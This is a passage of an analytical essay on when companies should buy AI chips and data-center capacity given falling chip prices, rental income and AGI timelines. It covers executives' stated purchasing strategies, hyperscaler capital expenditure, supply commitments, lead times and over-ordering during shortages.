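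The H100 example also omits the costs of the server, network and building, which are easier to count for a whole megawatt of capacity. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in October 2026 put the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. A megawatt powers about 480 GB300s, or nearly seven racks. Based on the price evidence, a GB300 rack costs about $4 million to $6.5 million, so the racks account for $27 million to $43 million of the total.

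The 33 percent drop in the cost of the same amount of computing applies only to the racks, not to buildings and power equipment, so it saves $9 million to $14 million. Delaying the full $50 million of spending by a year saves another $4 million in interest at 8 percent. Waiting a year therefore saves roughly $13 million to $18 million per megawatt.

The income depends on contract length. The revenue figures below come from Cape Fear Advisors, which took them from company disclosures or calculated them from filings. The short-term figure assumes 80 percent occupancy, and all three rows are net of $0.9 million for electricity.

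| Length of contract | Revenue per megawatt-year | Net income | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | $40 million | $31 million | $13–18 million |
| 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $19 million | $13–18 million |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | $9–18 million | $13–18 million |

Buying now is clearly better at short-term rents and slightly better at three-year rents, while at five-year rents the answer depends on the contract. The last row makes buying look worse than it is, because a five-year contract sets one average price for a period in which both sides expect rents to fall. That price is lower than what the chips would earn in their first year. Ornn's estimates imply that B200 rents in the fourth and fifth years will be 31 percent of the current one-month price. A provider that accepts a low five-year price gives up some early income in return for more certain income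 later.

Borrowing costs vary too much to use one interest rate for everyone. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that the cloud company CoreWeave pays 7 percent on most of its existing debt, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. At 15 percent, the gain from waiting rises to between $16 million and $22 million. That could persuade a company to delay buying chips for customers on three-year contracts, even though a richer rival would buy now.

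In 2026 waiting saved less than the rule assumes, because Blackwell hardware rose in price.

### When present income is enough

Current income justifies buying a chip, whatever the buyer expects about AGI, if the chip will earn back its cost soon enough and will earn more over the coming year than the buyer would gain by waiting.

As calculated earlier, a chip that lasts five years breaks even if it earns 46 cents a year per dollar of its price. After electricity, the H100 earns 58 cents at $2.35 an hour but 40 cents at the October 2025 rent, which is below break-even. The megawatt of GB300s earns 62 cents on short-term contracts and repays its full cost in about 2.6 years, not counting interest and staff. Buying the GB300s therefore makes sense on a three-year or a ten-year timeline, even if the chips are worth nothing after AGI arrives.

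The same holds for a lab that uses all its chips for research. If it did not own them, it would have to rent chips at the market price or do without the research.

The argument works best for chips that can start earning rent within a few months, in a building that already has power. A company that commits to a new data center today will earn 2028 rents, so it has to forecast demand, and its beliefs about AGI could be part of that forecast. High rents today therefore explain a rush to fill existing buildings better than they explain a decision to build new ones.

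Higher rental prices also make purchases less informative about buyers' expectations. When an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, the financial cases for buying and waiting were close enough that a buyer's expectations could decide between them. At $2.35, nearly everyone with a building ready had a reason to buy. An order from October 2025 is therefore better evidence of optimism than one from March 2026, though the buyer may have been optimistic about next year's customers rather than about AGI.

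Rental prices are not direct evidence of when anyone expects AGI. A company that signed a one-year lease in March 2026 needed the chips that year and could not easily get them elsewhere, so it would have paid the same price whether it expected AGI in 2029 or 2060. The price falls in November are equally weak evidence of longer timelines, because a lab may return old H200s when it has newer chips on the way.

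Prices for distant years might eventually be a better guide to what the market believes about AGI. If many traders expected AGI in three years and thought it would make computing power far more valuable, they should bid up capacity for the years after that. Ornn's B200 estimates show rents falling by more than two thirds instead, but cheaper new chips could explain that even if demand rose sharply. Li said in August that buyers were paying extra to secure capacity for longer, which does not fit easily with Ornn's estimates from the same month. Neither Ornn's estimates nor Li's account is a good measure of the market's beliefs about AGI until buyers spend large sums at published prices for 2030.

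## What company leaders say about when to buy

Three chief executives have publicly explained how their companies time purchases of AI compute. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was building for the earliest date superintelligence might arrive. Satya Nadella said Microsoft was spreading its purchases over several generations of chips. Dario Amodei expected extremely capable AI within about three years, but said Anthropic could not safely buy as much compute as that forecast seemed to call for.

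Zuckerberg spoke of superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything, and Amodei of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Neither gave a date for AGI as defined here, but both described AI more capable than AGI, so anyone who expects either within three years must expect AGI at least as soon.

### Building for the earliest date

On Meta's earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. He did not say who was right, but he called it the right strategy to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for "the most optimistic cases" (*Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

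Whether that is sensible depends on what Meta loses if superintelligence comes late. In the same statement, Zuckerberg said Meta would use the extra compute in its core business, which relies on AI to select posts and advertisements and could profitably use much more compute than it had. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build more slowly until it had grown into its capacity. Later in the call, he added that outside companies asked almost every week to buy AI services or computing capacity from Meta. Meta had not yet sold any, but he said it could if it had overbuilt. Otherwise, it would have built a couple of years too early and taken some loss.

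That loss could be large. With price-performance growing by 49 percent a year, the computing speed that $10 billion buys today will cost about $4.5 billion in two years. If Meta bought $10 billion of chips and left them idle for those two years, it would have overpaid by about $5.5 billion. If Meta sees a 20 percent chance of needing the chips at once and an 80 percent chance of leaving them idle, buying is worthwhile if having them ready when needed is worth more than $22 billion. If the core business recovers half the loss, that threshold falls to $11 billion. If it recovers all of the loss, Meta should buy even if it thinks early superintelligence is very unlikely.

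The fallback of using the compute for advertising therefore matters as much as the forecast, and Meta had some evidence for it. Zuckerberg said the company had repeatedly built what it considered aggressive amounts and then run short. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said Meta's estimate of its compute needs had risen noticeably in a single quarter. But a shortage today does not show that advertising could use a much larger fleet, especially since Li said the superintelligence lab's needs were growing fastest.

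Li also described a more cautious plan than the phrase "front-load" suggests. Meta was preparing data center sites so it could add capacity quickly when needed, and forming partnerships that kept its options open for 2027 and 2028. This resembles the pilot in Tewari's model, and it gives up much less than buying chips early would.

### Spreading purchases over chip generations

Two weeks later, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella described a different policy to Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel asked about a pause in late 2024, when Microsoft gave up a number of data center sites it had planned to lease. Competitors took them. Before the pause, he had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. He now expected about 9.5 gigawatts.

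Nadella replied that Nvidia had begun releasing new generations faster and that each needed different power and cooling. He did not want to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Microsoft could spread the 3.5 gigawatts of capacity over 2027 and 2028 instead of overbuilding by that amount in 2027.

The gain from spreading purchases depends on when the buyer needs the computation. Suppose a company can either spend its whole budget today or spend a fifth of it at the start of each of the next five years. If performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year and chips last at least five years, spreading gives the company 17 percent more total computation over the five years and a fleet 2.6 times as fast at the end. After three years, however, it has done 45 percent less computation than if it had bought everything at once, with two fifths of its budget still unspent.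 Nadella's policy therefore suits a company that does not need most of its computation within three years.

Nadella had other reasons for the pause besides chip generations. He did not want Microsoft to depend on one customer, OpenAI, and he wanted more capacity in Europe, India and the Middle East. If Microsoft gave up a site because it was in the wrong country, that decision is not evidence of when Nadella expects AGI.

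Patel asked what a cloud company should do if it expects in 2040 what OpenAI's Sam Altman expects in three years. Nadella gave no date but divided compute into two parts. He said Microsoft should treat research compute as a research expense and increase it steadily, perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years. All other compute should follow demand, though a company may build ahead of demand if it has a realistic plan for using the capacity. The pace for research compute is hardly cautious, since even tenfold growth every two years is more than threefold a year.

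The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* interpreted another of Nadella's answers as disbelief in AGI. Patel had described a single model that learns every job in the economy as its copies work. Nadella agreed that such a model would win outright, but pointed out that customers were using many models and said he expected this to continue. That is a prediction about market structure, and someone could hold it while still expecting several companies to build AGI by 2029.

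By the time of the interview, Microsoft was already renting from smaller cloud companies to fill gaps in its own capacity. Nadella was comfortable with this because Microsoft could now see the demand. But spacing out purchases saves money only if a company can rent cheaply in the meantime, and rents rose in 2026, which made that harder for anyone who had not already signed a contract.

### Patel's challenge to Amodei

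Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he was about 90 percent sure of AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" within ten years. He had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would come within one to three. Patel thought anyone with this view should want the biggest data center available, because AI that could do everything a Nobel laureate does would be worth trillions of dollars.

Amodei answered that customers might not start paying trillions for the AI until a year or two, or conceivably five, after it arrives. Even if AI discovers a drug quickly, the drug still has to go through trials, manufacturing and regulation. Large companies run legal and security checks even on software that is easy to install. An AI company has to reserve data centers one to two years ahead, so it must bet on its future revenue.

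Amodei illustrated the danger with Anthropic's own growth. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. The table shows what happens if growth is slower or comes a year late. The last column shows the same for $300 billion a year of compute, a more modest alternative he used later.

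| Revenue growth | Annual revenue at end of 2027 | After $1 trillion of compute | After $300 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | $0 | $700 billion left |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion short | $50 billion short |
| Tenfold, a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion short | $200 billion short |

Amodei said that nothing could save a company that had ordered $1 trillion of compute, even if its revenue were $800 billion. That is too strong, because a company with that much revenue could borrow, cut its research or sublet some chips. His argument does hold for larger shortfalls. If AI revenue disappointed across the industry, subletting would not help much, because chip rents would fall too. But by the same reasoning, a company that ordered $300 billion a year would also be in serious trouble after a one-year delay, unless investors covered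 the gap.

Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If existing companies didn't want to hire the geniuses, he said, they could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would achieve substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought the risk of going bankrupt first outweighed it.

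Later in the interview, Amodei explained why he expected diminishing returns. AI models improve roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to develop them, so each doubling brings a similar gain. Increasing spending from $300 billion to $1 trillion would therefore improve a model about as much as increasing it from $90 billion to $300 billion, but would cost an extra $700 billion rather than $210 billion. He also noted that raising research from 50 to 70 percent of a company's compute gives it only 1.4 times as much compute for research.

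This is a good argument against spending everything on training, but Patel was also talking about running the finished AI. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of it. The value of the second million geniuses compared with the first depends on how much useful work they can find, which the logarithm doesn't measure. Patel similarly said that the returns to an additional genius could stay high even if they were diminishing.

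Patel then argued that if the AI would arrive within three years, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei responded with estimates for the whole industry instead of Anthropic. He said the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and estimated that this would roughly triple each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. His description of the total as "multiple trillions" is therefore right for 2029 but a little high for 2028.

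Patel pointed out that the industry total does not show how much one company should buy. He guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at about $100 billion a year. Amodei said those numbers were too small but gave no others.

Patel concluded that Amodei's position would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions. Amodei disagreed, saying that in the slowest case he found plausible, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions in 2030.

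Amodei showed that a company can expect very powerful AI within three years and still have good reason not to buy all the compute it can. It must pay for the compute before it knows when customers will pay, and it may not survive a mistake. His argument rules out buying $1 trillion of compute a year for a company with $10 billion of revenue, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic should have bought half or twice as much as it did. He and Patel also didn't discuss cancellable contracts, which would reduce the risk of ordering too much.

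### Anthropic runs short

Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's compute would cover strong growth but not another full tenfold year. Anthropic then grew faster than a tenfold annual pace. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Growing at a tenfold annual pace from January would have brought the annual rate to about $42 billion by then.

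The demand came largely from Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic products that carry out tasks for users. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, the demand surprised Anthropic, which scrambled to sign deals with SpaceX, Google and others. Customers still ran into limits in the autumn. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. The figures were 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini.

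Anthropic also bought $5 billion of costlier short-term compute in one quarter, according to its stock market filing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Its entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Less than a third of that $8.9 billion went to serving customers, and most of the rest paid for research. Amodei had described a typical AI company as splitting its compute about equally between the two. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic put more into research than into serving customers despite the surge in demand, so its limits on customers came partly from how it chose to use its compute.

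Anthropic has bought far more compute than it had in February, but it has not abandoned the policy Amodei described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, about four times the annual rate of the first half. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. That average is roughly a tenth of the order Amodei had called ruinous, and Anthropic's revenue has grown at least sixfold since he said so.

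The contract terms also limit the risk. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone has a right to terminate. For example, Patience reports that Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a site, and that up to $44.6 billion with another provider, Nscale, depends on financing Nscale has yet to find. The headline total therefore overstates both the amount Anthropic is certain to owe and the compute it is certain to get.

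Anthropic also protects itself by spreading its orders among suppliers. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026) lists commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. Hsiao (2026) calls this buying a hedging strategy in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, and cites a $10 billion agreement with Volta, then a seven-month-old startup.

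Anthropic was able to meet an unexpected surge in demand in 2026 without committing to the same chips for five years, because it can end its SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice. By late November, it already seemed likely to return its H200s. But SpaceX can also give notice, and Cape Fear Advisors warns that Anthropic could lose this capacity before its longer-term replacements arrive.

The danger Amodei described remains. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes fixed sums while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has the money for now, since its November share sale raised about $81.3 billion, according to Patience, which is more than everything due in the following year. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an Epoch AI analysis, concludes from Anthropic's buildout that a lack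 of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute growth.

In hindsight, Anthropic's caution was expensive, and it would have earned more if it had ordered more compute by early 2026. The original decision was still not a mistake on that account, because Amodei had deliberately accepted the risk of turning customers away to avoid the risk of bankruptcy. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reported in October that Anthropic was urging its partners to finish data centers sooner because each additional server could be extremely profitable, a reason that does not depend on when AGI arrives.

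### A delayed training run

While Anthropic was signing these contracts, Amodei was arguing for slower progress. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. At the end of November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November so that the company could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

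Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment, security and similar projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The formulas for the best purchase date assume that chips start useful work as soon as the buyer has them. The delay shows that a company can have compute ready for a training run and choose not to start. If Anthropic had known about the delay in advance and bought the chips for the run six weeks later, it would have gained almost 5 percent in price-performance. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a company that is short of capacity for its customers can use the chips to serve them in the meantime.

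Longer delays would have a larger effect on when to buy. A company that expects to hold back its most powerful training runs for a year, by choice or by law, has less reason to buy chips for them now, even if it thinks it could build AGI within three years. An outsider who sees the company wait might wrongly conclude that it expects AGI to take a long time.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A buyer who expected a slowdown that long would have good reason to wait for better chips.

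### Investors, customers and recruits

All three executives had reasons to present their purchases in a good light. Zuckerberg was asking shareholders to accept a large rise in spending, and he gave them one justification if superintelligence comes soon and another if it does not. He was also hiring researchers, who want compute, and on the same call he promised an industry-leading amount of it. Nadella told Patel that a leading AI lab needs many GPUs per researcher.

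Microsoft sells computing capacity to companies that use many different models, so Nadella has an interest in a future in which no single model wins. When Patel asked whether he believed the AI labs' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue, Nadella pointed to the labs' own incentives, saying that a lab raising money has to "put some numbers out there" to pay for its compute.

Amodei said that Anthropic plans carefully, while some rivals had not worked out the risks they were taking. That claim is useful to a company that sells to large businesses, which want a supplier that will still exist in five years. In the November essay, he writes openly that such a reputation also helps with hiring. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

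The stated reasons may still be true. Zuckerberg may well believe that superintelligence could come soon, and Amodei's fear of bankruptcy follows from simple arithmetic. But each executive gave several reasons for the same purchases, and an outsider cannot tell which one led to the last billion dollars of spending.

On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute the company needed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). The remark deserves more weight than a self-serving one because a chief executive with new shareholders to reassure had little to gain from it, except some protection if the forecast proved wrong.

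## Orders, lead times and spending through 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $250 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and expect to spend nearly three times as much in 2026. The contracts they and other AI companies have signed for later years are larger still. Some cover chips due within months, and others cover buildings that will open in 2028 or 2029.

### Capital expenditure from 2024 to 2027

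The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the companies' results, with Microsoft's quarters added up to match calendar years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the 2026 figures, except Microsoft's third quarter, which is the total minus the other three.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
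| Amazon | 83 | 131 | 79 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 45 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135–145 |
| Total | 250 | 410 | 210 | 720–740 |

The companies treat leases differently, so comparisons between them are rough, but the upward trend is clear. Spending rose by about 64 percent in 2025 and will rise by nearly 80 percent in 2026 if the companies meet their guidance.

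They also raised their combined spending guidance during the year, from about $640 billion in January 2026 to between $720 billion and $745 billion by July. The total slipped slightly in October, when Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Some of the increase since January reflects a sharp rise in memory prices, which made the same servers more expensive, rather than extra computing.

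Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but the companies have not given figures. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely unless AI companies deliberately slow down. That would be growth of about 37 percent, less than half the 2026 rate.

Cash may limit the growth. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running its business and paying for long-lived assets, totalled $209 billion for the four companies in the year to September 2025. Over the following year it fell to $62 billion, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's free cash flow had been only $784 million in the second quarter, according to its *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's share price fell sharply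 when its free cash flow turned negative, despite good revenue.

Companies can keep building data centers by having partners pay for construction first. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners will put up about $33 billion of that, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Most of the construction spending will therefore not appear in Meta's capital expenditure while the work is under way.

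The four companies are also far from the whole market. Based on figures from secwatch.observer, 44 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October came from customers outside its "hyperscale" category of very large cloud operators. Sales to those customers had nearly tripled in a year. Some of them are cloud companies that rent the chips to the hyperscale operators.

Counting computing power avoids some of these accounting problems. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing power each year, spending on chips must have grown by about 69 percent a year to produce the 2.5-fold growth. More than half of the growth in new capacity therefore came from larger budgets, and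 the rest from better chips.

If sales of computing power keep doubling every nine months, the last nine months of sales make up about half of all the computing power ever sold. A company that stops buying for a year keeps its chips but quickly falls behind the rest of the industry.

### Separating chips from buildings

Of the four companies, only Alphabet separates spending on servers from spending on data centers in its October figures, as Fitzgerald reports them. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35 percent went to data centers. That is roughly $33 billion and $18 billion if nearly all its capital expenditure was for technical infrastructure. Alphabet depreciates servers over six years and data centers over seven to forty.

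The money for buildings has to be committed much earlier. For example, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, the developer SB Energy will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at a planned site in Ohio to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of the obligations for land, power and the building shell, and it expects the first data centers to be ready in its 2029 financial year, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029.

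With limited exceptions, the site will hold only Nvidia equipment, but the chip generation is still undecided. Nvidia estimates that each generation installed there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and it expects several rounds of upgrades over the 20 years. If OpenAI replaced its chips every six years, the site would go through three full generations costing $450 billion to $600 billion, which is more than the spending fixed by the lease.

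### Commitments by date

Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchase commitments were more than 4.5 times its expected capital expenditure for 2026. They cover energy and inventory as well as capacity, and Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to customers, so it will spend some of the money on machines it won't run itself.

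*五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Alphabet's total grew almost eightfold in a year, that Meta's commitments exceed $800 billion, and that the four companies and Oracle have together committed more than $3 trillion. Software generated the article from third-party data, so only the Alphabet total, which Fitzgerald's figures confirm, is reliable.

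The table uses Nvidia's published figures to show when payments on its main commitments fall due, in billions of dollars, as of July 26, 2026. The leases include some that Nvidia plans to pass on to other companies.

| Commitment | By January 2027 | February 2027 to January 2029 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components and manufacturing capacity | 92 | 175 | 12 | 279 |
| Cloud services for Nvidia's own research | 3 | 15 | 11 | 29 |
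| Agreements with AI cloud companies | 0 | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Data center leases not yet begun | 0 | 3 | 42 | 45 |

Ninety-six percent of the money for components and manufacturing is due within two and a half years, while 93 percent of the rent is due after that. Some of the leases start within a year or two, but they run for 15 to 20 years, so most of the rent is due in the 2030s.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, to $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Shilov puts the October total at $540 billion when commitments to customers are included. Nvidia's cost of sales was $24 billion in the quarter to July. At that rate, its July supply commitments equalled almost three years of costs, up from about a year and a half in April.

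Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on December 1 that revenue should grow about 75 percent in the financial year that ends in January 2028 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026)). That implies sales of roughly $740 billion that year. At that level of sales and Nvidia's latest profit margin, the $390 billion would cover about eight quarters of costs.

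The AI labs' commitments fall due later. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity. A year later, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion, of which about 8 percent is due in the first year and half is due after 2030. About $687 billion of that is fairly firm, and the rest is conditional or can be terminated.

OpenAI announced in late 2025 that it would buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. It aimed to have all the Amazon capacity running by the end of 2026. The Ohio capacity is for 2028 and later. Nvidia's guarantees take effect in phases as the site meets certain conditions. Nvidia also has an option to support a further 3.8 gigawatts, which should not count as a firm order by OpenAI.

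Adding these totals together can count the same machine in three companies' commitments before it is even in use. For example, when Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing, Google may order chips to meet the promise, and a chip supplier may order memory to build them.

### What a delay does to the order

Under the fixed-deadline rule, chips should start running about 2.5 years before AGI. A buyer then has to count back from that date separately for the building and the chips.

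Suppose a building takes two years, chips arrive six months after they are ordered, and the buyer can order the newest generation available at the time. For simplicity, ignore the chips' aging before delivery. A buyer who expects AGI in ten years wants to start computing in 7.5 years, so it should begin the building in 5.5 years and order the chips in seven. A buyer who expects AGI in three years wants to start in six months. If it has a building, it should order chips today. Otherwise, it can't start for two years and gets 27 percent less computation before AGI than a rival with a site ready.

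So a site is worth a lot today to a buyer that needs to build soon, but almost nothing to one that can wait until 2032 to start.

Lead times also force buyers to forecast demand. If delivery takes two years, a company that wants to keep pace with an industry growing 2.5-fold a year has to order 6.3 times as much new capacity as it is installing now. That order would only preserve the company's share, even though it looks like aggressive front-loading. If the company's demand then grows by only 50 percent a year, it will have ordered 2.8 times what it needs. With a six-month lead time, the same mistake would leave it with 1.3 times what it needs.

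In late 2026, delays were long for every part of the system. Kress expected Nvidia's supply to fall short of demand until at least early 2028, the trade publication Manufacturing Dive reported, and said memory prices were "headed even higher into next year". She repeated on December 1 that demand exceeded supply despite new export controls.

That forecast is plausible because chipmakers take years to add capacity. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Even a supplier that ordered equipment in mid-2026, when the shortage was obvious, would not get much extra output before mid-2028.

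Epoch AI estimated that a very large power plant would take two to three years to build, at the fast end of the two to six years that the largest American plants have historically taken. Data centers usually take one to two years, but xAI built its first Colossus data center, with over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years.

The recent contracts fit the slower end. The first buildings at OpenAI's Ohio site should open 18 to 30 months after the August agreement. Renting from outside suppliers does not avoid the wait when those suppliers are late, as Microsoft's reduced guidance shows. Nvidia now describes securing land, power and buildings as the "next critical phase" of the expansion. It also says many AI companies are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, which is why it guarantees their leases.

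### Growing in tenfold steps

A company that is unsure of the returns can limit its losses by growing in stages. Epoch AI argues that investors will prefer this to a single enormous bet. The company might increase its computing capacity tenfold, release products, and see what customers pay before deciding on the next tenfold increase.

Suppose a company is considering expanding from $1 billion of compute to $1 trillion. If it does this in one step, it risks the whole trillion if demand falls short. If it goes first to $10 billion, then to $100 billion and then to $1 trillion, it loses at most $10 billion if demand falls short after the first step. If everything works, the company still reaches the same size, but later, and it can keep using much of the equipment from the earlier steps.

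Ordering in stages adds a longer delay at each step, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, sites costing $10 billion to $30 billion take two to three years, and an expansion of around $300 billion, which would need new chip factories, takes four to five years. A company that waited for each stage to open before ordering the next would need seven to ten years for all three, plus any time spent studying the results.

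A buyer who expects AGI in ten years could just about do that, but one who expects it in three could finish only the first stage and perhaps the second. To go further, it would have to order a later stage before knowing how the earlier one turned out, so a short timeline removes much of the protection that buying in stages provides.

Epoch AI expected the delays to slow the whole industry. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was growing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment for longer lead times moved that date to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move it only to about 2032, so the later date depends on the delays accumulating. Epoch AI also says each tenfold increase could add only four months.

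Companies can reduce the delays by applying for permits before they have the money. Better tests of AI systems might also help, by revealing the systems' economic value before customer demand does. Heavy spending can sometimes speed up construction, as Colossus suggests, though Epoch AI says there is little evidence on by how much.

The spending record does not show the slowdown yet. The four companies' capital expenditure grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. New computing capacity is growing well below its 2023 rate, but growth that year started from a small base and would probably have slowed since then even with instant delivery. Epoch AI said labs might keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by using a bigger share of the compute they already had, so a slowdown in 2027 or 2028 would still fit its argument.

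Companies seem to have overlapped the steps instead of waiting between them. Anthropic has committed money for the 2030s, and Alphabet has committed several times its annual spending, long before the current expansion has paid off. Conditions and options in contracts still let companies put off some decisions. Nvidia can decide later whether to support the additional Ohio capacity, and Meta's data center partnerships leave it some choices to make in later years.

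### Shortages and inflated orders

When chips are scarce, a supplier has to decide who gets them, and a customer with a large, firm order is in a better position than one who might buy next year. This gives customers a reason to ask for more than they need.

Suppose a supplier can fill 60 percent of its orders and gives every customer the same share. A customer who needs 100 racks would have to order 167 to get them. If all customers did this, total orders would rise by two thirds although nobody needed more racks, and the supplier could fill only 36 percent of each order. Customers might respond by ordering still more. Once production caught up, they would cancel the surplus or resell it. Deposits and cancellation penalties discourage over-ordering, but they work less well when a customer expects to resell at a profit.

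Many buyers could expect that in 2026. Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta was getting "a lot of offers for compute at a significant premium" over what it had paid. A buyer with such offers seemed likely to lose little money by ordering too much.

The clearest evidence of over-ordering is the startups reselling rented capacity and the unsold servers reported in late 2026. Neither report gives a total, so they show that some buyers committed to too much, but not how common this was.

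Nvidia's component purchases are the best documented case of a large company ordering ahead. Its supply commitments rose by $160 billion in the three months to July, an increase it attributes mainly to memory, while its quarterly revenue grew by 18 percent. The $92 billion in payments due in the second half of its financial year exceeds the roughly $66 billion it would expect to record as cost of sales in those months, so Nvidia is probably paying for some components well before it sells the products that use them.

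That does not mean the orders were excessive. Memory cost several times what it had a year earlier, so Nvidia had to spend more for the same quantity. Prices were likely to rise further, so buying early was sensible. Nvidia said it was securing enough for "the next several years". If demand fell short, though, it would be left with the components or have to renegotiate with its suppliers.

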